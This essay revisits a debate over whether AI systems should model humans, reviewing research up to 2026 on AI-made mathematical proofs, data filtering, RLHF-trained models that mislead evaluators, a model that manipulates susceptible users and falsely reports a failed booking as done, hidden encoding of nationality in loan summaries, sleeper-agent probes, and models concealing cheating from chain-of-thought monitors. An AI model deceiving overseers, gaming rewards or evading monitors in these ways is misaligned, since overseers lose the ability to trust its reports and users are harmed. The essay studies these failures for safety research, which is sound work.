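By late 2026, some AI systems could do powerful science, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that any method needs at least 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, found the core of the algorithm with no human input, generating 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

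The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the VP≠VNP conjecture on 23 November. The conjecture is that, as a square grid of numbers grows, calculating its permanent takes far more additions and multiplications than calculating a closely related quantity, its determinant. Since the late 1970s, theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in their field.

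The Claude model that solved 3-SAT had learned from human writing, since language models start out by learning to predict text, most of it written by people. "No human input" describes how Claude worked on 3-SAT, not how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August another unreleased Claude model had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, but was sceptical of its own result and needed some encouragement. Anthropic suggested that the model might have learned in training how difficult open problems are and how limited AI models are. A problem's reputation for difficulty comes partly from mathematicians' failures to solve it, so even this model's attitude to its work seems to have included some knowledge of people.

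It is harder to say how much the human writing contributed, but an experiment from 2026 gives some idea. A computer scientist who had helped to write up another proof by an internal Anthropic model recognised its approach from notes that a student had left untouched since March 2023. The researcher gave the notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models, and each refuted an important conjecture in under half an hour. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts. The sample is tiny, with only one run per model using the notes, but it suggests that an unfinished human idea can determine whether a model succeeds. The notes were about mathematics, though, so the models learned nothing from them about how to please or mislead a reader.

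Garrabrant objected to AI learning about people, not to AI learning from them. Ordinary text contains both human knowledge and information about humans, and developers of the strongest systems have trained them on both. Shah was right that this would be easier than excluding the information about humans. The results don't show that a general scientific reasoner needs a model of humans, since nobody has built a comparable system without one.

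Learning from people also did not guarantee that the reasoning would be familiar. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is even to approximate the answers to many problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quoted the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She called the code at the centre of the proof "some alien craziness". She was describing the finished proof, which can be strange even if the thinking behind it was not. Still, her reaction weakens the hope that a system taught by humans will produce work that humans can easily follow.

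### Self-play and missing data

*Absolute Zero*, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, was the most direct attempt to replace human examples in general reasoning. They had one model invent short programming puzzles and then solve them. Each puzzle required it to predict a program's output, find the input, or write the program itself. Running the code showed whether the answers were right, so no human had to supply problems or solutions. The model outperformed comparable ones trained on tens of thousands of human-made examples.

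But Zhao and colleagues' main models were versions of Qwen2.5, which its developer, Alibaba, had already trained on trillions of tokens of text and code. When they started from one of Meta's Llama models instead, its written reasoning at one point described the aim of a puzzle as outsmarting other machines and "less intelligent humans", although the puzzles had nothing to do with humans. Self-play had improved the model's reasoning without removing what it had absorbed from text. AlphaZero did learn from the rules alone, but it learned only to play board games.

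Kumar and Garrabrant had expected an AI trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. If developers need the text, they could try removing the parts about people.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of removal on a different subject in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They wanted language models that could not help someone make a biological weapon, even if that person retrained them. They filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training,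 had lasted less than a tenth as long.

This is encouraging for Garrabrant's side because it shows that developers can keep a model ignorant of a subject without making it worse at everything else. It also resolves some of Christiano's doubts, at least for small models that can't work out the missing facts. But models with 6.9 billion parameters were already small in 2025, and the experiment provides little evidence about a system that could make discoveries in biology on its own. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when they were given it, for example through a search tool.

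Information about people would be much harder to filter out than dangerous biology, which is a small and fairly recognisable part of the written record. Deleting psychology textbooks would leave novels, court judgments, product reviews and arguments on internet forums, which all show how people think and what persuades them. Even a mathematics paper is written to convince a reader. A filter that removed all of this might leave little besides formal proofs, measurements and computer code without its comments, and developers would then lose most of the text that made general reasoning easy to learn. The search-tool problem would also be worse, since any scientist who asked the finished system a question would give it new information about people.

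## Whether overseers can tell honest reasoning from manipulation

Garrabrant saw no hope of telling manipulation from honest reasoning in a system that models people. He thought that even the easier test, whether a system was thinking about people at all, might take 20 years to develop. A listener asked whether a tool that could detect thoughts about agents would also detect an optimiser hidden inside a system. Garrabrant expected training to produce "giant spaghetti code" that optimises in ways nobody can neatly separate into levels, but he then softened this, saying the problem might be solvable.

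Shah expected feedback on reasoning, combined with other kinds of oversight, to work well enough. He also suspected that systems usually learn the behaviour their developers intended, though he said this needed a lot of caveats and asked listeners not to quote him on it. If he was right, overseers only have to catch the exceptions, and a mediocre detector may be enough. If training often produces manipulation, the same detector will miss a lot of it, and developers who retrain a system until the detector stops flagging it may end up with one whose manipulation it can't catch.

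### Measuring what a system knows about people

Even the easier test needs a measure such as mutual information, which only makes sense for things that vary. To calculate the mutual information between a system's contents and human nature, researchers would need to know how likely each possible version of human nature is and how the system would have turned out under each. Charlie Steiner, another listener, raised this need for a probability distribution. Garrabrant agreed and thought the calculation would also be intractable.

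Researchers have only one human species to work with. If Y can take only one value, knowing it removes no uncertainty about X, so H(X|Y) equals H(X) and

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 0

A system with a perfect understanding of human psychology would get the same score as one that had never heard of humans.

Garrabrant's credit-scoring analogy avoids this problem because applicants differ in race. A second model, the adversary, checks the first by predicting each applicant's race, and developers can grade its predictions because it isn't given the answers in advance.

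A comment below Christiano's June 2021 post explained why this is hard to copy for facts about humans in general. Suppose the adversary has to work out, from the internals of a physics system, whether people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it. After some training, it will have learned that they do and will answer correctly without looking at the physics system. Developers could give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn such facts, but then the physics system might store the relevant information in a form that a weak adversary can't read.

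### What approval teaches a model

Language models learn from human writing, so their overseers already face the harder task of judging systems that can model humans. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether training for human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well with it.

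In the experiment, one language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

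| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; preferences of the public on a chatbot website | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; two easy automatic tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when defending wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models misled people far less often, so the original reward had caused the problem.

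This supports the 2019 argument about independent audits more strongly than GPT-2's summaries did. The researchers noticed the flaws in the GPT-2 summaries that their labelers liked, whereas training on the preferences of strangers on a website produced answers that fooled a separate group of paid readers. The programming result also complicates Shah's point that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people. No person rated the programs during training, but Wen and colleagues had chosen the two easiest tests because they resembled the checks people make, and the model learned to fool the human evaluators too. The evaluators were short of time and the models were small, so the numbers may not hold for careful experts or stronger systems.

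Wen and colleagues also examined the programming model's internal activity with a probe, a simple detector that uses the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Earlier researchers had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. That probe had a 99.3% chance of ranking a random flawed program above a random good one, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues built a more flexible probe and tried many settings, but on their own model it did little better than guessing.

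They concluded that models deliberately built to deceive are a poor test for detectors. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent switched between two behaviours, while their own model may never have represented its faulty programs as faulty. In that case, their model was exploiting people's weaknesses without any deceptive thought for a probe to find. That would be a bigger problem for Shah's hopes than a well-hidden lie, which a better probe might find. But this was one kind of probe on one small model and doesn't rule out better methods.

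### Picking out the susceptible

A model can also learn to manipulate only the people who are susceptible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful act, it learned to recognise those users from their background notes and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

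An overseer who read 50 of these conversations at random would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the one Williams and colleagues had started with.

The defences Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training material, did little to stop the harmful advice but made models look better on the standard tests. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

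Garrabrant worried that modelling people is close to manipulating them, and this is a good example. The model identified users it could exploit from the same details a therapist would use to work out what a patient needs. But Shah had never defended training a system to please its users, and therapy involves a lot of human modelling however developers train a system to provide it. The users were also simulated, and Williams and colleagues admitted that some of their set-ups were unrealistic.

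Williams and colleagues then asked the therapist model to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. Quite often it also wrote that it would manipulate the user, so someone reading its reasoning would have caught some of the manipulation. But they warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

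An overseer might try the simpler rule of treating any withholding of information as a warning sign. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that this rule would also flag well-meaning systems. They studied a version of CIRL in which neither the human nor the AI can see everything. Even an AI with exactly the human's goals must sometimes choose an action that shows the human less than an otherwise equivalent action would. For instance, hiding a minor fact may be its only way to signal a more important one, or the human may make more mistakes when shown everything.

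Emmons and colleagues did not call this deception, because a human who knows the AI's overall policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. But an overseer doesn't know the policy, and can't tell whether the AI is being manipulative by looking at one action at a time.

### Feedback on the steps

Process-level feedback was a large part of Shah's case for optimism, and he later helped to develop a version of it at DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, with Shah as senior author, proposed a way to stop a system from learning plans that cheat over several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the first step of a task to increase the total reward:

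r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second and so on, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) replaces everything after r₁ with a₁, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

r₁ + a₁

The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. It gains nothing from a first step that secretly sets up a later trick.

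One experiment closely resembles Garrabrant's credit-scoring analogy. A version of Google's Gemini model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. A second model read the rewrites and penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

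With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the penalty, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that her income barely covered her expenses. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

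The researchers established this by changing the nationality and checking whether the decisions changed. Nobody can vary human nature in the same way. In one run they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality but still hid it. They thought the model had probably been reluctant to mention nationality from the start. So the penalty had not caused the hiding, which was rewarded because a hidden clue improved the final decision.

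MONA can limit performance, because a system can't learn a brilliant plan if its overseer doesn't see the point of the steps. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which experts first took for a blunder. MONA will almost always get less of the measured reward than ordinary training, but this can be a good thing. In a programming experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests for its own code, while the MONA model scored lower on its own tests but better on ones it hadn't seen. The protection is also easy to lose. The hidden clues returned when the approval came from simulating the loan decision that would follow instead of from judging the rewrite.

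MONA does not stop a system from manipulating the person who gives the approval, which is its most important limit for Garrabrant's question. Farquhar and colleagues proved that it removes the incentive to influence later rewards but leaves the incentive to influence the current one, so a single step that flatters or misleads the overseer can still earn a system reward. They hoped that other forms of oversight would catch such manipulation, since a trick within one step is often easier to spot than a plan spread over many. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to need it.

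### Reading a model's reasoning

Farquhar and colleagues also warned against using a monitor as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning, because a system may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving. They compared it to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a case of this that Google later found in its own training, where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

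Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted details of a small run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any released model. Words related to cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before.

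Shah's 2021 position relied on overseers both reading a system's reasoning and correcting it, but correcting the reasoning can make it less informative to read. Google's answer is to leave the reasoning alone in training, which keeps it useful as a warning but gives up a direct way of improving it. Overseers can still give feedback on the steps a system takes, as in MONA, because this doesn't require penalising what the system writes while thinking.

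A model that can't control what it writes in its chain of thought can't easily hide anything there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control. But Cheng pointed out in October that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lot of control, more than any newer model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it did not exist yet.

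In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expected models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. They reported that OpenAI's models get better at reasoning without writing anything down as they get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over its written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues considered the measures of both abilities imperfect.

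Developers may be able to train models to produce reasoning that is more useful to monitors. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their final output, as measured by mutual information. The measure works here because researchers can collect as many pairs of reasoning and output as they like. The method helped all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors after earlier training. The training involves no monitor that the model could learn to evade. But the results show only that the reasoning became more informative about what the model will do. A reader who is open to manipulation may still approve of that reasoning.

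### Shah's later view

When Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Shah still thought that ordinary alignment methods would probably prevent a catastrophe. He had not seen a convincing argument that AI systems will turn against people by default, only arguments that they might. He agreed that developers could easily and accidentally train a system to deceive them. But he expected training tasks to last a month at most, so he thought a system would most naturally learn to cheat for a high score within that time rather than plan to take over the world. He knew of no argument that ruled out short-term cheating growing into long-term ambition.

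He also expected many of the problems, including the difficulty of oversight, to appear early enough for researchers to work on them. Methods that worked on systems too weak to take control would still have to work on systems strong enough to do so, and a system that could detect when it was strong enough might behave well until then.

Wiblin asked Shah whether the good behaviour of current models made him more confident. Shah said not particularly, because his original worry was about systems whose arguments people can't follow or whose reasoning is too alien to monitor, and he did not think current systems were like that. Their good behaviour was therefore weak evidence about future systems. The same caution applies to the failures that Wen and Williams found in much smaller models.

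On one point, Shah had moved slightly towards hiding information from AI. He recalled that researchers used to like the idea of adding alignment research to a model's training text so that the model could help with the work. He said opinion had since reversed, and one reason for filtering that research out was to keep a misaligned system from learning in detail how its overseers planned to control it. This would hide the overseers' methods but not human nature, so it is far narrower than what Garrabrant wanted. Christiano's objection still applies, because a capable enough system may work out what was left out.
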